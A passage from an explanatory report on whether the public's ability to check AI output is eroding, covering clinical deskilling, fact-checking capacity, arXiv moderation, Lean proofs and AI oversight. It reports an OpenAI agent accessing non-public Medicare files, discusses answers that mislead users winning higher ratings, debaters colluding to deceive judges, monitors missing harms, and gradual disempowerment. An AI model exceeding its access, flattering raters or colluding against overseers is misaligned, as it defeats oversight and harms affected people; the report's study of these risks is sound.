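For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but it doesn't rule out a somewhat smaller loss. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

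Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after the AI is gone. The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out small growths, which a less attentive doctor may be most likely to miss.

Pedersen and colleagues describe another reassuring study, a three-year one by Okumura and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI, doctors' adenoma detection without it did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. As in Norway, what doctors learned over such a long period could have masked a loss of skill.

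Trainees who have AI from the start may never develop the skill at all, a different risk that Richardson and colleagues call "never-skilling". But in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better. The study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result.

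### Pilots, programmers and older tools

Evidence from other professions is more limited or older. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on doctors' skills after AI exposure, the Polish one. For software engineering, Margondai and colleagues found only industry data and programmers' own reports.

Aviation has a longer record of how automation affects skills. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń and co-authors cite another study in which manual flying suffered too. Diagnosing a failure is more like checking an AI answer than manual flying is, because both require a person to notice that a usually reliable system has gone wrong.

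Research on older tools also gives reason to doubt that a decline is inevitable. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. They also cite an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults, in which technology users had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because people stop using technology as their minds fail. By contrast, people who relied heavily on satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. Calculators also rarely give wrong answers, so their users had little need to practise catching mistakes.

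### When nearly everyone uses AI

Studies of AI users need a comparison group of people who don't use AI, and such people are becoming scarce. In the first wave of the Deggendorf study, three of the 21 participants didn't use ChatGPT. In the second wave, two of 36 didn't, and in the third, every participant used it.

As more people use AI, those who still avoid it also become less typical. When half the population uses it, the non-users include many ordinary people who haven't started yet, but at 95% they may be mostly people who distrust it or are rarely online. Those people's checking habits probably differed from everyone else's to begin with. They also see AI answers in search results, so they aren't free of its influence.

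Something similar may have happened in medicine. Before the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. AI appears to help if only the two later rates are compared, but both were lower than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits because doctors in the non-AI groups were already used to working with it. Zhou replies that this depends on whether those doctors had used AI, which would have to be checked for each trial. Busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered both later rates.

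Comparing heavy users with light ones is a poor substitute for following the same people over time. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), people who used AI more frequently also reported thinking more critically about its answers. This association can't show whether using AI taught them to do so or whether careful people use AI more because they get more out of it.

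Researchers can still create a comparison group by taking AI away from randomly chosen people for a while, as Agarwal and Sen did for two weeks by hiding Google's AI Overviews. A year-long version, with tests at the start and end of how people check what AI says, would show whether they regain skills or habits when they have less AI. It couldn't show what those people would have been like if they had never used AI. For that, researchers need measurements from before AI arrived, which the Polish and Norwegian clinics had and the Deggendorf study did not.

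## Records of fact-checkers, reviewers and reference works

Most people check few claims themselves and rely on fact-checkers, encyclopedia editors and scientific reviewers to catch errors. Many of these groups kept records before chatbots arrived, so they have a baseline that most studies of AI users lack. But the records mostly cover how much work comes in and how much gets done, and rarely show what share of the errors the checkers caught.

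### Fewer fact-checkers

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University in the US, has tracked fact-checking projects around the world since 2014. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025 and a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. The June 2026 total is still more than twice the figure of about 180 that the Lab counted at the end of 2016.

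The main cause of the recent fall seems to be a lack of money. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025, and the Irish company Logically Facts stopped publishing after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years. In a survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), three quarters of responding organisations described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in 2025.

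The fall in the number of projects probably understates the loss of capacity, because a newsroom that halves its team still counts as one project. The Lab also revises its old totals when it finds projects it had missed. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) gave a total of 443 projects for June 2025, and the total a year later was just over 1% lower. Compared with the revised 2025 total, the fall was about 4%. The 2025 census also reported a drop of about 6% in the number of fact-check articles, which is a closer measure of work done.

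Even if the number of fact-checkers grew, they would miss most chatbot errors. They mainly check politicians' statements and popular social media posts, which are public, and cannot see a private conversation in which a chatbot gives a patient bad advice.

### Notes written by the crowd

Social media companies increasingly rely on their users for corrections. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers in the Community Notes programme write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note becomes public only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This rule makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but it also delays their publication.

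Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, review research in which a published Community Note cut reposts by 46% over the next two days. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut reposts by about half, while those that took more than 47 hours had almost no effect. The average helpful note takes 26 hours to appear. Over four years, only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note received a public one, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a figure of 9%. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably wrong or unnecessary, but simulations suggest that the system also blocks more than 40% of the genuinely helpful ones.

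Wack and colleagues studied about 2,250 posts about vaccines and asked 382 people how hard the claims would be to check. The harder a claim seemed to check, the less likely its post was to get a public note. The researchers think raters avoid notes that take effort to evaluate, though the people who judged the difficulty weren't the ones rating the notes. If this explanation is right, crowd notes are least useful for plausible errors, the kind that fluent AI text tends to contain.

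Meta has started a similar programme in the US. In September 2025, a Meta executive said users had written 15,000 notes, of which 900 were public, according to the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025). Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, compares those 900 with around 35 million fact-checking labels on Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one fact-check can label many copies of a post.

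Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for crowd notes on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. It found notes on 3.0% of the posts on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. These figures are more useful because the analysis starts from posts that someone else had already examined, so it comes close to measuring the share of errors caught. However, the posts AFP chooses may not be typical of false posts, and the crowd may be correcting different ones. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the old US programme. Indicator's and Meta's figures can both be right if most of the notes are on posts that AFP did not examine.

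Crowd notes may also depend on the fact-checkers they are replacing. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) treats the two as complementary and warns that Meta's withdrawal threatens fact-checkers' finances. If volunteers cite fact-checkers' articles as evidence, they will have less to cite when fewer are published.

The volunteers' work has shrunk too. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of X's notes that raters find helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024. Indicator describes research in which contributors, notes and ratings all fell in number in the three months after the launch of Grok, the chatbot built into X. The timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the declines. But if people ask Grok instead of requesting a note, they lose a safeguard, because a chatbot can answer without agreement from people who usually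 disagree.

AI also writes some of the notes. Its share of those rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. The R Street Institute's *New R Street Study*, which covers 423,915 notes, reports that AI writers outperformed human ones. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so this is a promising way to use AI for checking. But it will do little for hard claims if too few people are willing to rate the notes about them.

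### Wikipedia's missing visitors

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also check claims for others, and AI Overviews may be reducing their audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated the effect using Google's staggered launch of Overviews, which became standard in the US in May 2024 but didn't reach the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe.

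The study compares about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. The table shows the average number of monthly visits per article from search engines.

| | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
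| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search visits fell in English, German and French, so AI Overviews can't explain the whole drop in English. The difference-in-differences method uses the change in German to estimate what would have happened in English without Overviews. English visits fell to 84.3% of their earlier level and German visits to 89.2%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 94.5%, a relative loss of 5.45%. The same comparison with French gives a relative loss of 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

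The effect on people who saw an Overview was probably larger, because these averages include readers outside the US, users of other search engines and the many searches that produced no Overview. This may partly explain why the loss is so much smaller than the drop in clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

The estimate assumes that, without Overviews, English traffic would have moved in step with German and French traffic. They did not drift apart significantly before the launch. But the result remains statistically significant only if any later divergence unrelated to Overviews was at most about 40% as large as the biggest one before the launch (35% for French). A comparison with Japanese articles gives a loss of 16.5%, though it covers a shorter period and a less similar audience. The evidence that Overviews reduced visits is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction.

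Fewer visits could eventually mean fewer editors, since editors start out as readers and earlier research suggests that a larger audience motivates them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raise this possibility but didn't measure it. They cite a study which found that popular new articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its launch. The study also found weaker evidence that people edited those articles less. A 5% fall in visits wouldn't necessarily cause a 5% fall in editing, because people who only want to look up a date were unlikely to correct the page anyway.

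If Wikipedia editing did decline, AI answers would become less accurate too, because Overviews often cite Wikipedia and could repeat mistakes that no editor has fixed.

Unlike Wikipedia, most news sites need visitors to earn money. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a press report from August 2025 that linked AI Overviews to a 25% drop in publishers' referral traffic. That figure doesn't show how much of the drop AI caused, because traffic also depends on how Google ranks sites and how interested readers are in the news, and both change over time. Roughly 70% of the fall in English Wikipedia's search traffic also happened in the German and French editions, and publishers' losses may likewise have several causes.

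Whatever the cause, a publisher with less income can afford fewer investigations like the one that exposed the pancreatic cancer advice. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that 100 million visits bring an advertising-funded site roughly $0.9 million to $3.1 million.

### More papers than moderators can handle

Scientists often post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before other researchers have reviewed them. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The monthly number roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

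From October 2026, arXiv lets each person submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. It calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The chair of its editorial advisory council said in a statement that a fairly small group of authors was taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time with low-quality work (quoted in Gault, 2026). Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

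Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, but restricting how much each author can submit doesn't limit the total if the number of authors keeps growing.

arXiv has also tried to make authors do more of the checking. In May 2026, it announced a one-year ban for those who submit papers with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it on so many papers.

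These figures are good evidence that claims are growing faster than the capacity to check them, but they don't show how many false results get through. Some of the extra submissions are worth having, because AI helps people do sound research faster as well as write bad papers. The moderators decide only whether a paper meets arXiv's standards; they don't verify its results, and didn't when there were half as many papers.

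### 722 manuscripts and a proof checker

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI put them in its own online repository rather than on arXiv, where a single author submitting two papers a month would need 30 years to submit that many. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT's Pro version. Mathematicians can take months to review a single difficult paper.

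OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a wrong plus or minus sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two relied on the same work. Because the total number of errors is unknown, the three withdrawals can't show what share was caught.

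About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn papers did. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as Lean code, and a program tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and results it has already checked. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, so it would normally catch a sign error that broke an argument.

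Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a Lean check counts as independent verification even when the author is an AI. AI has made these checks much easier to run. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can now use AI models to verify their own papers, a rare case in which AI reduces the work of checking as well as the work of writing.

Someone still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would accept no proof of it. A mistake that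 made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Reading the statement is usually, but not always, much less work for an expert than reading the proof. One company's AI recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem famous for its long proof, and the definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups.

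Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is meant to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean hasn't checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it had, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think a computer had checked everything.

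### Why there is no Lean for diet advice

A proof checker works because a mathematical proof contains everything needed to judge it. Most everyday claims depend on facts that aren't in the text. For example, whether people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty food depends on how patients fare on different diets, which doctors learn from studies and from treating patients. Someone using the proof checker Lean could write "fatty food harms these patients" as an assumption and prove that they should avoid it. Lean would accept the proof because it checks whether the conclusion follows from the assumption, but it can't check whether the assumption is true.

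Computers can check parts of some everyday claims. They can redo a sum, confirm that a quotation appears on the page it supposedly came from, or look up whether a cited paper exists. Looking up papers would catch many of the invented references that arXiv wants to keep out. But a real paper may say something different from the claim that cites it, and finding that out usually means reading the paper.

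## Why public checking matters for overseeing future AI

Reading a cited paper to see whether it supports an AI's claim is a small act of oversight. The argument that the public's checking matters for controlling future AI systems has four steps:

1. AI systems will do more important work, including work that few people can judge unaided.
2. Some of that work will be wrong, or will go against what users and developers intended.
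3. People can correct a system only if somebody notices the fault and others believe the report.
4. If the public gets worse at checking, fewer faults will come to light and fewer people will believe accurate reports of them.

The weak point in the argument is the link between the general public's ability to check AI and the work of the people who oversee it. The public could affect oversight by rating AI answers, reporting faults, and judging developers' claims as voters, jurors and legislators. The public could also become so dependent on AI that restricting a system is no longer practical.

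### Rating AI answers

Developers train AI models partly on people's preferences. In a common method, people say which of several answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. The AI then learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

When raters don't check facts, they reward whichever answer sounds better. Suppose they compare 100 pairs of answers, and in each pair the wrong answer reads more smoothly than the right one. If they check the facts in 20 pairs and judge the rest by style, they prefer the wrong answer in 80 pairs, and the AI learns to write more answers like those 80.

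*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. The researchers used an AI tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind of severe risk, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than usual. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the risky answers higher.

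The researchers mostly couldn't see what people believed or did afterwards, so these ratings don't prove that users were fooled. The share of rated conversations with such problems appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

A less careful public might make AI training worse, but this is conjecture. Developers can test the raters they hire, or pay specialists instead, and they also train models on material that AI generates from written principles. They have less control over which users rate answers by clicking the thumbs-up button.

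### Noticing what an AI system did

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The dates below come from *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's account.

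| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier training and tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

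The Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI, 84 days after it happened. More careful checking by the public would have helped little, because people looking up Medicare statistics probably saw nothing unusual. The agency's security staff had a better chance of finding traces of the breach.

Outsiders caught Google's faulty advice to people with pancreatic cancer because anyone could read it. This one incident can't show how often outsiders notice such faults first, and nobody can count the faults that everyone missed. If AI systems increasingly act on people's behalf instead of just answering questions, the public may see a smaller share of their faults.

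### Judging what developers say

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Australian voters can't check that statement, however skilled they are, but government investigators with access to the portal's records may be able to.

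Developers also make choices about the public's exposure to AI, and these choices are hard to see from outside. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025. AI answered 1% of the searches about Covid in 2024 and 66% in 2025. In 2025, it showed sources for only half of its Covid answers, compared with 92% of its answers on other subjects. They say companies rarely announce such changes.

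Aral and colleagues link the jump to a January 2025 order by President Trump that ended federal efforts against online misinformation, and write that the change came "almost overnight". But they ran one round of searches each year, so they can't tell whether the change came days or months after the order. An individual user would have been even less likely to spot the pattern, because it took thousands of repeated searches to find.

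Voters can still decide whether investigators and researchers get the money, legal powers and access to data they need. A public that can't tell a sound investigation from a company's press release might not support providing them. This is plausible but still conjecture.

### Losing the ability to do without AI

A society that can't work without AI answers will find it hard to restrict or replace the systems that supply them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a broad version of this worry, arguing that humans could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power.

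"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to function. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore the public entirely.

If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them. Competition would speed up the change, because companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that let AI decide.

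They also argue that losing influence in one area would weaken people's influence in others. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers with AI could use the money to lobby against restrictions on it. A government could tax those companies and support the people who lost their jobs, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Eventually people might lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, and have no way to regain it.

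Checking matters to this argument because people need to know what AI systems are doing in order to vote or boycott effectively. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it can do the job, which could leave fewer people able to check its work. But careful checking wouldn't be enough, because a government that no longer needs its citizens wouldn't start needing them again just because they noticed.

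The argument relies on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on human work, so there is no direct test of what would happen in one. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, questions the starting assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people smoothly lose power to AI include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise against technologies they fear, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss would be smooth. However, people can resist a loss of control only if they notice it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control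 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that they might not notice until they have already ceded authority. If public resistance is the main safeguard, the public's ability to check what AI says matters more.

Evidence that people are becoming unable to work without AI is thin. *I started with a workplace question*, another forum post, describes a survey in which daily AI users reported the most deference to AI and the most difficulty doing tasks alone, but people who already found their work difficult may use AI more. When Agarwal and Sen hid Google's AI Overviews for two weeks, people were just as satisfied with their searches. A hospital that had reorganised its work around AI might find it much harder to stop using it.

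Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In their view, the loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Checking what AI says is such a skill, unless something else does the checking reliably.

### How a non-expert can judge expert work

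Scalable oversight is the study of ways to supervise AI systems whose work people couldn't fully check unaided. For example, someone who knows nothing about aviation might have to judge whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research into aircraft that didn't exist yet. An AI adviser could argue persuasively for either answer.

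One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to decide which side handled the disputed points better, which doesn't require knowing much about aviation. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with questions about aircraft and other specialised subjects. In five experiments, 507 people without relevant expertise chose between two answers before and after getting help. About half began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

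| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain of 16 percentage points from debate was statistically significant. But judging by the percentages, only about 92 people took part in that experiment, too few to show that their final score was clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point gap in final scores between debate and a single adviser could also be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people good judges.

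Group voting looks more promising. People's confidence after a debate was also informative. Across the debate and group experiments, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of all judgements. An overseer could accept these confident judgements and send the rest to someone with more time or expertise.

Experiments with AI judges show more directly how the judge's ability affects the outcome. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used code and logic tasks whose answers a computer could verify. One AI proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker one judged. The criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds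 of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers settle their disagreement step by step. With the weakest AI judge, the cooperative method did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with the two stronger judges it did about 3% worse. Weaker judges seem to find it easier to follow an agreement than to decide between opposing arguments. With the cooperative method, though, two advisers who share an error can agree on it.

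None of these studies tested whether people who are better at checking make better judges of AI debates. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident at first gained about four points more from debate, but the difference could be due to chance, and low confidence isn't the same as low ability. The argument that public skill matters therefore has to rely on experiments with AI models, in which the judge's tendency to check mattered as well as its ability.

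### Why a few specialists might be enough

Flying is safe because engineers and regulators inspect aircraft engines, even though passengers don't. AI oversight could work the same way. OpenAI's own review uncovered the Medicare breach, while journalists and medical specialists exposed the diet advice. A country needs perhaps a few thousand people who can examine AI systems closely, and it can train them even if everyone else stops checking.

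If people became worse at checking AI on average, there would still be plenty of candidates to oversee it. Suppose checking ability follows a bell curve, and only people at least three standard deviations above today's average are good enough to oversee AI. In a country with 50 million adults, that is about 67,500 people. If everyone's ability fell by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 34,000 would still qualify. That is half as many, but still far more than the number of oversight jobs.

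Specialists could do the checking, which is a strong objection to the claim that oversight depends on the average person. But specialists also have to learn their trade, and in experiments, people who had AI do the work learned less from it. If beginners in a field hand their early tasks to AI, there may be fewer experts in 20 years, however many there are today.

Specialists also need independence. The people who discovered the Medicare breach worked for the company responsible, which took nearly four weeks to tell the Australian government. Outside specialists can act sooner only if a law or contract gives them access, and public support can help them get it.

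Specialists have an advantage over the public only while they understand the work better than the AI does. When an AI produces a result that no expert can follow, experts are in the same position as Carro and colleagues' participants, who had to judge arguments on subjects they didn't know.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act follows the specialist model. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the rules as of 27 July 2026 require companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

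The system must also be supplied to users in a form that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest requirement, because the experiments on AI literacy training suggest that people can know about the bias and still miss errors.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the law doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. An overseer with ten seconds per case will probably accept most of the system's output, whatever their training. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether human oversight is effective.

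The Act has stricter rules for systems that identify people at a distance, such as from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the second check adds little if both misjudge the same faces. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do great harm.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the oversight rules unchanged but weakened the AI Act's rule on AI literacy. Providers of AI systems and organisations that use them previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must only "take measures to support" its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms.

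The new literacy rule took effect in late July 2026, but the oversight rules don't apply yet. The same reform postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A company could probably meet the weaker duty by offering a course, even if its staff were no better at catching errors afterwards. Both rules also apply to people who use AI on behalf of an organisation, so neither requires anyone to help a person at home judge a chatbot's advice about diet.

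### Could AI do the checking?

AI could help people check more than they ever did unaided, even if their own skills fade. In the earlier invented example of verification capacity, people caught 12% of errors in year one and 4% in a later year, mainly because they checked less. Suppose a tool flags doubtful answers and links to outside evidence, and people then check 40% of wrong answers instead of 10%. Half of those checks are independent, and 60% of the independent checks succeed, down from 80% because people are out of practice. The catch rate returns to 12%, and a better tool would push it higher.

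Some evidence supports this hope. Churina and colleagues' fact-checking assistant made people's verdicts more accurate while they were using it. But Margondai and colleagues point out that in experiments, people working with AI often do worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Most of the experiments in the largest review came before today's models and often used simple systems, so its results may not apply to current AI.

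Other tools don't rely on people's judgement. A proof checker can test every step of a mathematical argument, though it can't test most everyday claims. Automated monitors can read all of an AI agent's actions and raise an alarm, which no human team could do at the same scale. A good monitor might have caught the Medicare agent on the day it got in. For faults of this kind, investing in monitors would probably achieve much more than improving the public's skills.

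Some alignment researchers go further and expect future AI systems that share human aims to solve the whole problem. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* takes this seriously but asks how people would get such systems. People who got them by gradually handing over decisions they couldn't check might not know whether the systems shared their aims.

### Who checks the checker?

An automated monitor can fail too, and its failures are easy to miss because a missed problem looks the same as no problem. AI debate has a similar weakness. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors.

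Adding a checker can also make others check less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in the two pairings where debate didn't help, the AI judge's rate of verification fell by tens of percentage points when a critic was added. The judge treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. The experiment didn't include people, but they might well check less too once they know that a monitor is running.

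Checking a monitor takes much less work than checking everything it reads. Suppose 5% of the actions a monitor approves are harmful. An auditor who recognises every harmful action has a 95% chance of finding at least one by examining 59 approved actions at random. An auditor who recognises only half of them would need to examine 119 for the same chance. Losing half of the relevant skill only doubles the work, which supports the view that a few specialists can oversee a large amount of AI activity. At more realistic rates, such as one harmful action in 10,000, the sample would need to be hundreds of times larger, but would still be a small part of what a busy system does.

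However, the auditor needs to be able to recognise at least some harmful actions, or they will find none in a sample of any size. If the auditor hands the audit to another AI model that misses the same harmful actions as the monitor, it will also find nothing, and the monitor will appear to be working perfectly.

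## Which indicators would show a decline

A poorly chosen national statistic could lead a government to think people are checking AI output well when they are not. Several organisations have proposed ways to track how well people check information, but none has yet published repeated measurements of how many AI errors the public catches.

### What researchers have proposed

Lai and colleagues found in a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that work on measurement is at an early stage. Of the 86 publications they reviewed, nine were one-off studies that claimed to measure an effect of generative AI. These looked at whether people could tell AI content from human content, how much people trusted their own ability to do so, or whether AI content affected their memory. None tested whether people notice mistakes in an AI's answers. Two other publications suggested measures for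 a whole society, such as tracking trust over time or studying what happens after a sudden change in policy.

Carnegie also brought together 16 investigators and researchers, who settled on four questions for any study of change. How will researchers detect that AI produced something? What is the baseline? Is the setting contained, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else could have caused the change?

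These questions are hard to answer even for a narrow topic. To find out whether fabricated papers are eroding scientific knowledge, researchers would need to know how many unreliable papers journals retracted and rejected before AI. Databases record the retractions, but only editors and reviewers know about the rejections. Researchers would also need a repeated survey of trust in science.

*The Generative AI Paradox* proposes five measures of "epistemic security", which is roughly a society's ability to agree on what is real when forgery is easy. One is the share of widely seen media with verifiable proof of origin, and another is how reliably investigators can trace content to its source as forgers adapt. Neither measures whether people catch errors in AI answers. A third is how much controlled exposure to manipulation changes what people believe or do.

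The remaining two indicators, correction latency and verification load, apply directly to AI answers. Correction latency covers how long a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic and how far the correction spreads. Verification load is the effort needed to authenticate claims, including the burden on honest people of proving their honesty. The paper has no data on any of the five indicators, but it predicts that both latency and load will rise. Anyone who collected the data could test that prediction.

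According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is a lack of methods for detecting how society is affected when many people lose decision-making skills. The report mentions one practical tool, the "reliance drill", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI.

The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of a United Nations scientific panel describes existing evidence as snapshots that don't show the cumulative change over time. The panel says standard measures of capacity for AI governance count inputs, such as training programmes. It argues that capacity is also an outcome, which AI affects by changing people's skills and how much they over-rely on it. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

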